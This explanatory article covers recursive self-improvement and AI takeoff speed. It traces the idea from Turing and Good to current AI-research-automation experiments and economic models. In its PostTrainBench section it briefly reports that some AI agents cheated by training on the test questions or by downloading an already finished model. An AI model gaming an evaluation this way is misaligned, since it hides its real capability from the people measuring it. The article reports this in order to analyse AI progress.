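# Recursive self-improvement as a route to AGI, and the criticality argument about takeoff speed

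## The argument and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. Humans may still do much of the work, and the term does not imply that progress speeds up. The idea matters mainly as a possible route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and from there to AI far beyond human ability. An AGI is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all cognitive work at human level. Recursive self-improvement was a topic for theorists for decades, but by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, and the leading companies were aiming to automate AI research.

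People often confuse the question of whether recursive self-improvement can reach or surpass AGI with the question of how fast it would proceed. Whether it can depends on what AI systems can learn and on whether each improvement helps to bring about the next. Its speed also depends on factors such as the supply of chips and the length of a training run, so the process could work and still be slow.

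### The premises

In its simplest form the argument goes like this:

1. A system can learn any cognitive skill to human level.
2. AI research is such a skill.
3. The system can therefore improve AI.
4. The improved system is better at improving AI than the one before it.
5. The limits on repeating this are compute (computing power), data and time.

If all five hold, AI keeps improving past the human level, at a pace that no longer depends on the number of human researchers.

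Premise 3 follows from the first two, provided that "human level" covers the whole of AI research and that the system costs no more to run than the people it replaces. Premise 4 is a separate claim, because a system might produce a successor that is better at law or chess but no better at research. The successor might also be better at research but face harder problems, because the easy discoveries have already been made. Premise 5 is partly a concession that something still holds the process back.

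Premise 1 assumes a system that can learn any skill to human level. Such a system is already an AGI in the "can learn to do" sense, so an argument that starts there can only explain how AI gets from AGI to something greater. To explain how AI reaches AGI, the argument must start with a less capable system, one that is good enough at AI research but still poor at plenty of other work. This starting point is plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that AI research and development may well be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies that want to automate it have unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

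### Turing, Good and Yudkowsky

The argument's idea of a learning machine comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950) estimated that writing a program with the abilities of an adult mind by hand would take about sixty programmers fifty years of steady work, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred to write a program like a child's mind and educate it. He didn't expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

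That is a loop for improving AI, run by a human. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and designing learning machines is presumably one of those fields, but he does not propose in the paper that a machine do the experimenter's job. He does ask whether a machine's ideas could multiply like neutrons in an atomic pile. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he gave on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, where he said he expected machines to outstrip human powers soon after they began to think.

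The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess what principles its successors would use, since ultraintelligent machines would be designing them. He also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

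The forecast failed, but that is little evidence against the argument. "Unquestionably" is the weaker point, because Good's definition guarantees only that the machine can design better machines than people can, not that each design will improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. The philosopher David Chalmers later identified the missing assumption and named it the proportionality thesis (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). It holds that, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. This is a more precise version of premise 4, and most of the technical literature since has been about whether it is true. Good also started from a machine far above human level, so the first step of his argument is safer than that of the modern version, but his starting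 point is much harder to reach.

The term "recursive self-improvement" came later than the argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term in 2001 and 2008, and says he plausibly coined it. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and improve itself, and says the most likely outcome is a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent very quickly. By 2008 he was making a stronger claim. The LessWrong wiki summarises his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008) as saying that a process able to improve other processes, once applied to itself, should either flatline or "FOOM" (shoot upwards), and is very unlikely to produce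 anything that looks like progress on a human scale.

Yudkowsky had in mind a program editing its own code. The wiki entry on *recursive self improvement* suggests that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks than for purpose-built seed AIs. Yet the systems now in question are neural networks, as Good had guessed. They usually write the software and run the experiments that go into training a different, later model rather than rewriting themselves, so the word "self" now applies only loosely.

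### Three definitions and one set of facts

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the broadest definition of recursive self-improvement. It includes everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the AI modifies its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and even if the gains soon fizzle out. Ord's early examples include using AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, in 2016, and to design a faster way of multiplying matrices, in 2022.

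In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by contrast, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic define recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. A month earlier, Anthropic had used a looser sense in its research agenda, which referred to AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described this as recursive self-improvement.

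Cunningham and colleagues think the term is used too inconsistently to keep, and propose *self-sustaining acceleration* instead. Their test is whether the growth rate of AI capability still rises as capability rises when outside inputs, including human labour and training compute, are held constant. A system that improves by 10%, 12% and then 15% in successive years on constant inputs meets this test, but one that improves by a steady 10% a year does not, because its growth is exponential but its growth rate stays the same.

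As of May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. By Ord's definition, this had been recursive self-improvement for some time, but it does not meet the definition used by Favaro and Clark, who write, "We are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure this. Their calibration puts the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at about 15%, and their back-of-the-envelope estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9%, so the answer by their test is also no.

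A fully automated laboratory in which each generation gained less than the one before would meet Favaro and Clark's definition but fail the acceleration test. A laboratory with a fixed human staff who still approved every experiment might pass the test without meeting their definition. Full automation matters a great deal for human oversight, but it is a poor guide to speed.

The confusion also appears in AI companies' public statements. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems" at about the time that Anthropic was placing RSI in the future. The two companies could have made these statements without disagreeing about any facts.

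### Training, inference, experiments and efficiency

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that determine its output for a given input. In *training*, computers process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust these numbers to improve the outputs. One training run for the largest models can take three months or more. *Inference* is running a finished model to do a task such as answering a question or writing code. *Experiments* are trial runs, usually much smaller than the final training run, that test whether a new idea works. All three use compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide its compute among them.

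*Software efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of computing yields. It rises with better algorithms, data and code. Cunningham and colleagues measure the algorithmic part by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months.

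Efficiency matters to the argument because AI labour comes from running models (inference). In the simplest mathematical models, including one that Ord discusses, the amount of AI labour is the available compute multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it. Suppose a company can run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher on its chips. If the copies find a way to run the same model with half the compute, the company can run 20,000 on the same chips. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, the compute of one such developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

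Ord points out that making more copies of an AI is different from making the copies more intelligent. A model of this kind describes an explosion of labour, and he regards it as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The growth equations in this literature still mostly concern efficiency, since nobody has a good measure of intelligence to put in them.

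### Three loops, and what takeoff speed means

AI can feed back into AI by three routes, and they differ mostly in how long one trip around takes.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce better AI on existing chips. Chan and colleagues focus on this loop because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once. In the hardware loop, AI helps design better chips or make more of them. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, but factories take years to build. In the economy-wide loop, AI raises economic output, and part of the extra income pays for more compute and data collection.

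The slower loops matter because they can loosen limits that the software loop can't change. If research stalls because there are too few chips to run experiments, better algorithms may not help much, but a richer economy can buy more chips. A forecast of progress over decades has to consider all three loops, while a forecast of progress within months has to rest almost entirely on software.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and *takeoff speed* is how long that passage takes. In Yudkowsky's account of a "hard takeoff", an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more hardware, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. He contrasts this with a gradual view that he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, in which AI systems take over more and more of the world's work and growth speeds up until the whole economy doubles in between a month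 and a year, which would still be very fast by historical standards.

"Intelligence explosion" also has different meanings. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for models in which capability goes to infinity in finite time, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that to happen literally. Self-sustaining acceleration can still be slow. If capability took ten years to double, then nine, then eight, it would be accelerating, but people would have plenty of time to notice.

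### Where the objections fall

The main objections bear on different premises, and some of them concern only speed.

- Skills that depend on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the physical world, as in much of biology, count against premise 1, that a system can learn anything to human level.
- The objection that AI lacks the judgement to choose good research problems counts against premise 2, since on this view the most important part of AI research is not yet a skill that machines can learn.
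- Tasks that resist automation count against premise 3, because a system that does nine tenths of the research still has to wait for people to do the rest.
- Diminishing returns count against premise 4: the successor may be a better researcher and still make less progress, if the remaining discoveries are hard enough.
- Shortages of compute for experiments, or of good data, turn premise 5 against the argument, since a limit that is tight enough stops the loop.
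- Long training runs also fall under premise 5, but they bear mainly on how fast the loop turns.
- The possibility that AI becomes superb at AI research and little else leaves all the premises about research standing, and denies that the loop leads to AGI.

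## From learning any skill to improving AI

The first three premises imply that a machine that can learn any skill could learn AI research and then improve AI, but they don't specify what anyone would build. One of the more concrete suggestions is in a comment on *AGI in sight*, an early 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, staff of the AI company Conjecture argued that AI companies could probably overcome any remaining obstacle to AGI within months of trying. The commenter asked how close AI was to "criticality", the nuclear engineer's word for the point at which a reaction just sustains itself, and thought the only remaining obstacles were labour and compute.

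### A test bench for general learners

The proposal starts with an "AGI gym", a set of tasks so varied that only an AGI would do well on all of them, and a scoring rule that rewards generality. It also needs a software framework in which a short file describes a whole AI system: which neural networks it contains, and how information passes between them. One cycle then goes like this:

1. A program fills in the file, and so proposes a candidate system. At first this program is a simple reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from a score, and most of its proposals are bad.
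2. Computers train the candidate's neural networks.
3. The candidate attempts the tasks, which involve text, sound, vision and the control of a robot's body.
4. The program receives the score and uses it to make better proposals. In a longer version of the idea, the best few candidates survive, provided they differ enough from each other, and propose the next round themselves.

The commenter would later add one more task to the gym, filling in the file to design a better AGI. This task makes the process recursive because candidates earn points for being good designers. Otherwise, the scheme is an ordinary automated search in which a person chooses the top-level designer.

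Much depends on the scoring rule, which is meant to reward the ability to learn over a stock of learned tricks. The scheme's defender told Peter Twieg, a sceptical commenter, that an architecture which had mastered 100 games and then did extremely well at a 101st on its first try would earn far more than one that hadn't.

The commenter acknowledged that building a very good gym would take a lot of work, and that people would then have to build the framework and stock it with components from published AI papers. Each candidate would also need a great deal of compute, since it would probably be larger than any model of the time. Nobody could afford to search through thousands of candidates the size of today's largest models. A realistic version would train small ones and guess which designs would still work at a larger scale.

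Another problem, which the comment doesn't mention, is that new AI designs take much longer to test than skill at a game. A candidate can play a game in the gym in seconds and learn from the result, but getting an accurate score for a new AI design requires training the new AI. Candidates therefore get the least practice at the skill the loop most depends on. The longer version partly remedies this by storing the scores of designs tested in earlier rounds and returning them at once when a candidate proposes the same design. That would teach a candidate what past researchers found, but give it little practice at finding anything new.

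AI companies did not build this system. They built models that write code and run experiments, which is a much better way to propose designs than blind search through a file of settings. But the cycle of proposing, training, scoring and keeping designs is much the same, and it raises much the same questions.

### Does the argument assume AGI?

Premise 1 assumes an AGI, so the argument is circular as an account of how AI reaches AGI. At first sight, the test bench avoids this problem because it starts with a poor designer and uses the score to pick out the occasional good design.

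But the first item on the commenter's list, a benchmark on which any agent that scores well is an AGI, relies on the assumption again. Nobody knows how to write such a benchmark. A system that has many separate skills but learns new ones badly might do well on any finite set of tasks. Twieg thought this was the likely outcome. He argued that connecting a model like GPT-4 to a chess program and training it on the results would make it very good at chess but no better at the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. He allowed that training on a hundred very different games might work better, but thought earlier attempts at general game-playing agents had not gone well.

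Two claims survive the charge of circularity, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that a system short of AGI, but good at AI research, could discover how to build an AGI. This would fail if AI research were so varied that only a general learner could do it, because recursive self-improvement would then begin only after AGI existed. The claim doesn't require AI research to be fully automated. A tool that makes human researchers twice as productive also brings AGI closer, if research can discover how to build it.

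The other is that a general learner, however it came about, could take AI beyond human level. There is reason to expect at least some further progress, because human researchers brought AI to its present state and are still improving it. A system that matches them at the same cost should be able to continue their work. It is harder to say how far it would get.

The commenter who proposed the gym expected it to stall at a "low superintelligence", because people had written the tests and their understanding is limited. Once candidates got nearly full marks, the score would no longer guide further improvement. Another commenter replied that human engineers face this problem all the time and solve it by writing harder tests. A system as able as those engineers could do the same. This seems right for chess or mathematics, where a machine can set itself problems well beyond human ability and still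 check the answers, but less obviously right for running a company.

### What copying adds to human level

Once a company has trained a model that does research as well as a human expert, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Reaching human level at research could therefore add far more than one researcher to the company's staff. Each human researcher, by contrast, takes a couple of decades to educate.

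Chan and colleagues estimate how many that would be. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI alone, on their figures, has enough inference compute to produce about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. To turn tokens into workers they use a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one human working day. Dividing the two gives

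10<sup>13</sup> tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> researchers,

or 20 million. They allow for the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025). Epoch started from reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, for running models. It combined that with usage statistics to get a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day, then converted tokens into labour in two ways. One uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The other uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, which was between 100,000 and a million. An older approach ignores tokens and divides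 the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's computing power.

| Calculation | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, research tasks | 20 million (2 million to 200 million) |
| Epoch AI, speed of human thought | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, hour-long software tasks | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Epoch AI, both methods combined | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
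| Computing power of the brain | about 100,000 |

The first four rows all use the same method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, even the lowest figure in the table is ten times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch estimates at roughly 10,000, including people who aren't researchers.

The estimate has several assumptions built into it, and some of them are generous:

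- An expert-level system costs about as much to run as today's models. Chan and colleagues state this one openly.
- The tokens that a model produces in eight hours buy a day's worth of expert research. The benchmark runs show how much models wrote, which is a different matter from whether they did the job as well as an expert would.
- The company uses all of its inference compute for research and none for customers.
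- Twenty million researchers can usefully work on AI at the same time.

Changing the first and third assumptions gives a sense of how much room for error the estimate has. Suppose an expert-level system costs a hundred times as much to run per day of research, and the company devotes a tenth of its inference compute to it. The estimate then falls from 20 million to 20,000. That is still more than the thousands of researchers a leading company employs, but the margin is no longer large enough to be conclusive.

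The cost might not stay high for long. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance with language models has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of cheaper hardware. At those rates, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in eight months to a little over two years. They add that, under full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

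The assumption that researchers can all work at the same time is the hardest to repair. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that progress may depend on how well research can be divided among millions of virtual researchers, who must then be coordinated and their results recombined. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Twenty million workers also won't make two thousand times as much progress as ten thousand if most of them are trying the same obvious ideas. The workforce figure is best read as a measure of how much labour would be available, not how much it would achieve.

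### Human level at what?

A machine could match the average person at almost everything and still be useless for AI research, which the average person can't do. The scheme's defender on LessWrong was willing to call such a machine an AGI. It would be worth a fortune, but it would not start recursive self-improvement. The argument depends on a system reaching the level of people who do AI research well.

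That is a stronger requirement, but the premise is about what a system can learn, and the average person hasn't spent ten years studying machine learning. Also, only one system has to learn to improve AI, because the company can then copy it, whereas human students each have to learn the skill themselves.

The harder version of the objection concerns the very best researchers. Chan and colleagues concede that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, a merely competent model could add millions of workers but little progress. They also see this as hopeful for the loop, because a gain in ability would then be worth more than the headcount suggests. If the objection is right, the loop would be harder to start but stronger in its later stages. As of autumn 2026, the leading models were superhuman at parts of the job but unreliable at others. GPT-6, for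 example, failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### Skill, and the efficiency of learning it

François Chollet, a researcher best known for the programming library Keras, has a deeper objection to the test bench. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. By this definition, two systems with identical scores in the gym could differ enormously in intelligence if one needed a thousand times as much practice.

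The bonus for the 101st game is an attempt to capture what Chollet has in mind, but it becomes less effective with repeated use. After many rounds of selection on the same benchmark, the surviving designs will be those that happen to suit its tasks, including the supposedly new ones. To prevent this, people would have to keep writing tasks that no earlier candidate had influenced.

It is less clear that poor learning efficiency would stop the loop. AI research is one profession, and an inefficient learner can learn it if a company pays for the data and compute, which it has to do only once for every copy to benefit. Efficiency should matter most at the frontier of research, where no large collections of examples exist yet. It also matters for the claim that the loop leads to AGI, because a system that needs a new and expensive training project for each occupation would take a long time to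 learn nearly all of them.

Chollet's distinction reappeared in a practical form in November 2025, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared a superintelligence to a brilliant, eager teenager who doesn't start out knowing every job but can learn any of them, and he expected much of that learning to happen after deployment.

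### Learning on the job

Patel had made a related argument in an essay that June. He wrote that good employees are hard to replace mostly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements over months. The models he used did none of this. They might adapt within a conversation, but they lost whatever they had learned when it ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then writing instructions for the next student, who has also never played and couldn't learn from written instructions alone, however good they were.

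This ability is usually called continual learning, and people inside the companies also took its absence seriously. According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the arrival of AGI to continuous learning at the GPT-5 press briefing in 2025.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks that people who expect AGI from language models misunderstand how skills are learned. When they imagine an AI learning to run a restaurant, they describe a research project in which someone collects emails and files from successful restaurant owners, trains the model on them, and perhaps builds a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human restaurateurs don't learn that way. Byrnes points out that the world's eight billion people all have roughly the same brain design, and a person who wants to learn industrial design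 can just work it out.

One reply to Byrnes was that the difference is real but may not matter much, because if AI systems can carry out those training projects quickly and cheaply, the result is still a system with the skill. Byrnes agreed that this would follow, but doubted that the projects would be quick and cheap. They are often slow or expensive, and sometimes the data doesn't exist.

The condition looks easier to meet for AI research than for restaurants. A company has complete records of its own experiments and can train its next model on them. That model would then learn, after a delay of some months, what a human team would hold in its heads. This is a slow kind of continual learning, and the delay affects the speed of the loop more than whether the loop works. Copies of a model could also share skills directly, whereas a surgeon who learns something from a difficult operation can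 describe it to colleagues but can't pass on the skill directly. Epoch AI notes that if millions of digital workers could learn from their work and share what they had learned, AI systems would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do.

Whether Patel's objection applies to AI research probably depends on how much of good research requires judgement that takes months of work on one problem to form and leaves few traces in the records. If most of it does, models without continual learning will remain assistants. If little does, the objection is fairly weak for AI research, though still sound for most office jobs.

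### Skills that nobody can score

Both the gym and the more recent training methods need a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. As Twieg argued in 2023, self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, worked for the board game Go because computers can play games quickly and score them easily. Nobody has a formula for scoring novels, so nobody could train a machine this way to write better novels than George R. R. Martin.

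The scheme's defender replied that a system doesn't need every skill to improve itself. Software, driving, logistics, construction and manufacturing all have results that a machine can check, and a system with all of those skills could build and improve copies of itself without ever writing a good novel. This is quite a strong argument that the self-improvement loop could work, but it doesn't show that the loop would lead to AGI, because plenty of valuable cognitive work is more like writing a novel than like playing Go.

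Twieg also doubted that self-play could work for mathematics problems, but later results have contradicted him. Chan and colleagues describe how recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. By 2026 such systems were settling mathematical questions that had been open for decades. The range of problems considered checkable has grown, and it may grow further. Chan and colleagues think the key question about data is how widely this approach generalises. They expect it to work well for AI research, since an AI agent can make a change, run a test and see whether the change sped up its own progress. It may work much less well for biology, where feedback is slow and noisy.

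### When research skill runs ahead of the rest

These objections all leave open the possibility that AI becomes extremely good at improving AI but improves much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues work out what that would look like by splitting capability into *narrow* capability, which helps to find better algorithms, and *broad* capability, which produces value in the wider economy.

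Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input. Write A for software efficiency, C₁ for narrow capability and C₂ for broad capability. Acceleration in A requires

(effect of A on the rate of new improvements) + (effect of C₁ on that rate) × (effect of A on C₁) > 1,

where each effect is an elasticity. The first term covers the way that past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The product covers the loop through AI researchers: better algorithms make AI better at research, which produces more algorithms. C₂ doesn't appear anywhere in the condition. A laboratory's research could therefore accelerate on its own while its models made little progress at law or management.

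Broad capability also accelerates only if the total stays above one after adding another term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity. This term measures how the effect of A on C₂ changes as A rises, and it is negative if algorithmic gains improve other skills less and less.

Software efficiency can accelerate while growth in broad capability slows. As a made-up example, suppose the first term is 0.3 and the product is 0.8. The total is 1.1, so software efficiency accelerates. If the superelasticity is −0.3, the total for broad capability is only 0.8, so its growth slows. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, it is growing about 26% faster than at the start, while broad capability is growing about 37% more slowly. An observer inside the company would therefore see an acceleration while an observer outside would see a slowdown.

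Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the superelasticity might be negative because ordinary scaling could be enough to pass humans at optimising algorithms, while a shortage of data holds back other practical skills. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. But they call the clean division into narrow and broad a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably reach a good deal of mathematics and coding, because those are also easy to check, and some of it might spill over into work that is harder to check.

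Research skill also has several parts. AI might speed up one part of the work and leave another alone, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this produces a *growth spurt*, a real but temporary acceleration. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that process by a factor of ten, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If it cuts it by a factor of a thousand, the total is still slightly above 50. The overall gain cannot exceed a factor of two until something improves the other half. A spurt can also end because a process is close to its limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can only double in efficiency.

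Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in trying out a new architecture. They acknowledge that this is a guess from first principles, and they would like companies to publish the data that could test it. If they are right, this counts against the claim that a narrow research system could reach AGI. Getting AI to learn new skills efficiently, or to learn continually on the job, would probably require a new architecture or training method. To test one, a company may have to train a large model and then watch it learn for months.

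## Experiments in which AI improves AI

Testing a new architecture is expensive, so most published experiments in which AI improves AI work on something cheaper. In some, the AI may change only the *surrounding program*, the prompts, tools and ordinary code through which a model reads files, runs commands and checks its work. In others, it may change the code that trains or runs a model, or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The difference matters because a better surrounding program does not change the model inside it, and a better training method contributes to recursive self-improvement only if somebody uses it to train the next AI that does the research.

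### Rewriting the surrounding program

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own source code. In each cycle, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions and gives it the logs of a task it failed. The agent proposes a change to itself and writes the code. The new version attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it still works as a coding agent. After 80 cycles, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On another programming benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 31%. A run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

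The successful changes were sensible engineering, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generates several solutions and picks one. In another version of the experiment, the original agent did all the editing, so improved agents could not use their new skills to improve themselves further. That version gained less, so at least part of the improvement was recursive.

But the language model stayed the same throughout, so the experiment could only find better ways of using abilities the model already had. Such gains are presumably limited. Newer models score far above 50% on SWE-bench with quite simple surrounding programs, which suggests that the model matters more than the program around it.

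### Rewriting the code that trains and runs models

Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to write variations on a program, scores each variation with an automatic test, and builds the next round from the best ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, list its results among their evidence that agents can improve on well-studied code. AlphaEvolve made one important routine in Gemini's training run 23% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. Because the routine is a small part of the training run, the speedup cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1%.

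This loop feeds back into itself because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, but it is very weak. A 1% saving makes the next model only slightly cheaper to train, and Google can't get a further saving from the same improvement.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set an agent to work on the training code of a small language model. The agent changed the code, trained the model for about five minutes on a single H100 chip, kept the change if the result was better, and tried again. It made about 700 attempts in two days. Around 20 of the changes helped and could be combined, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. Karpathy had missed all of these improvements when he tuned the code by hand. They included new settings for the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) and even a different random seed. Cunningham and Shetty report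 that he called the adjustments "real" but not ground-breaking research.

The richest data come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers a related contest about optimisers. The company, which sells computing power and training tools, had 18 models attempt it without human help, in a total of 153 runs. Lower scores are better, and the starting score was 3,290 while the best human score was 2,600. The table shows the share of that gap that some of the models closed in their best runs.

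| Model | After 24 hours | At its best | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5's gains slowed sharply but did not stop. In a run of 811 experiments, it cut the score by 280 points on the first day and by another 284 over the following week or so. Opus 4.8's gains slowed much less, though its run was shorter. Most of the runs are too short to show where the models would have stopped improving.

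Kimi K3 also ran inside a different surrounding program, where it closed 46% of the gap in 5.1 days, compared with 52% in 3.6 days in the first. After 24 hours, the two runs had closed almost the same share of the gap. Each result is a single best run, so the later difference could easily be luck, but on this task the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the choice of program.

None of the models beat the human record. Closing 82% of a gap that people have already closed is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than a new record would be, because people already knew that better methods existed and a recent model's training data may have described some of them.

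### Changing the weights

TTT-Discover (January 2026) keeps training a model on its own attempts at a problem while it works on that problem. Cunningham and Shetty include it for its result on TriMul, a routine used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold. It found a version more than 15% faster than the best human one. The engineers who had set the task judged its strategy similar to that of the best human entries, but better executed. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars.

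Here the AI itself becomes better at the task as it works on it. But the training is meant to produce one excellent answer to one problem, and there is little reason to think that a model tuned to speed up TriMul is better at AI research in general.

PostTrainBench, which Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues published in March 2026, tests agents on work closer to what AI companies do. An agent has ten hours on one H100 GPU to train a raw language model, which can only continue text, to do well on a benchmark. The best agent averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the finished versions that the models' own developers had released. Agents could beat the developers on a narrow target. One trained a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that somebody else had already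 finished.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents, because the developers had far more than ten hours and one chip. But it also lets the agents specialise in a way that a company selling a general product can't. Each run consists of one round, so the newly trained model doesn't go on to train another.

### The apple-picking model

In many of these experiments, the agent finds several improvements quickly and then struggles to find more. Cunningham and Shetty explain this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person, including some that people have overlooked, but it can't reach the high ones. A person works more slowly but can reach every apple.

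Let *s* be the share of apples within the robot's reach, *X* the money spent on people and *Y* the money spent on agents. People find unpicked apples at a rate *h* per dollar and agents at a rate *a*. Then

apples remaining = *s* · e<sup>−(*hX* + *aY*)</sup> + (1 − *s*) · e<sup>−*hX*</sup>.

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can.

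As a made-up example, suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a person would for the same money. With *h* equal to 1 for every $10,000 spent, the results are as follows.

| Budget | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

At a budget of $2,000, the agents appear twice as good as the people. But $20,000 spent on agents would not achieve far more than $20,000 spent on people, because running an agent again mostly repeats improvements it has already found.

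A company that understood this would use both agents and people. In the example, it should spend about the first $1,800 on agents and the rest on people. It should switch once an extra dollar achieves more when spent on people, which happens well before the agents fall behind in total.

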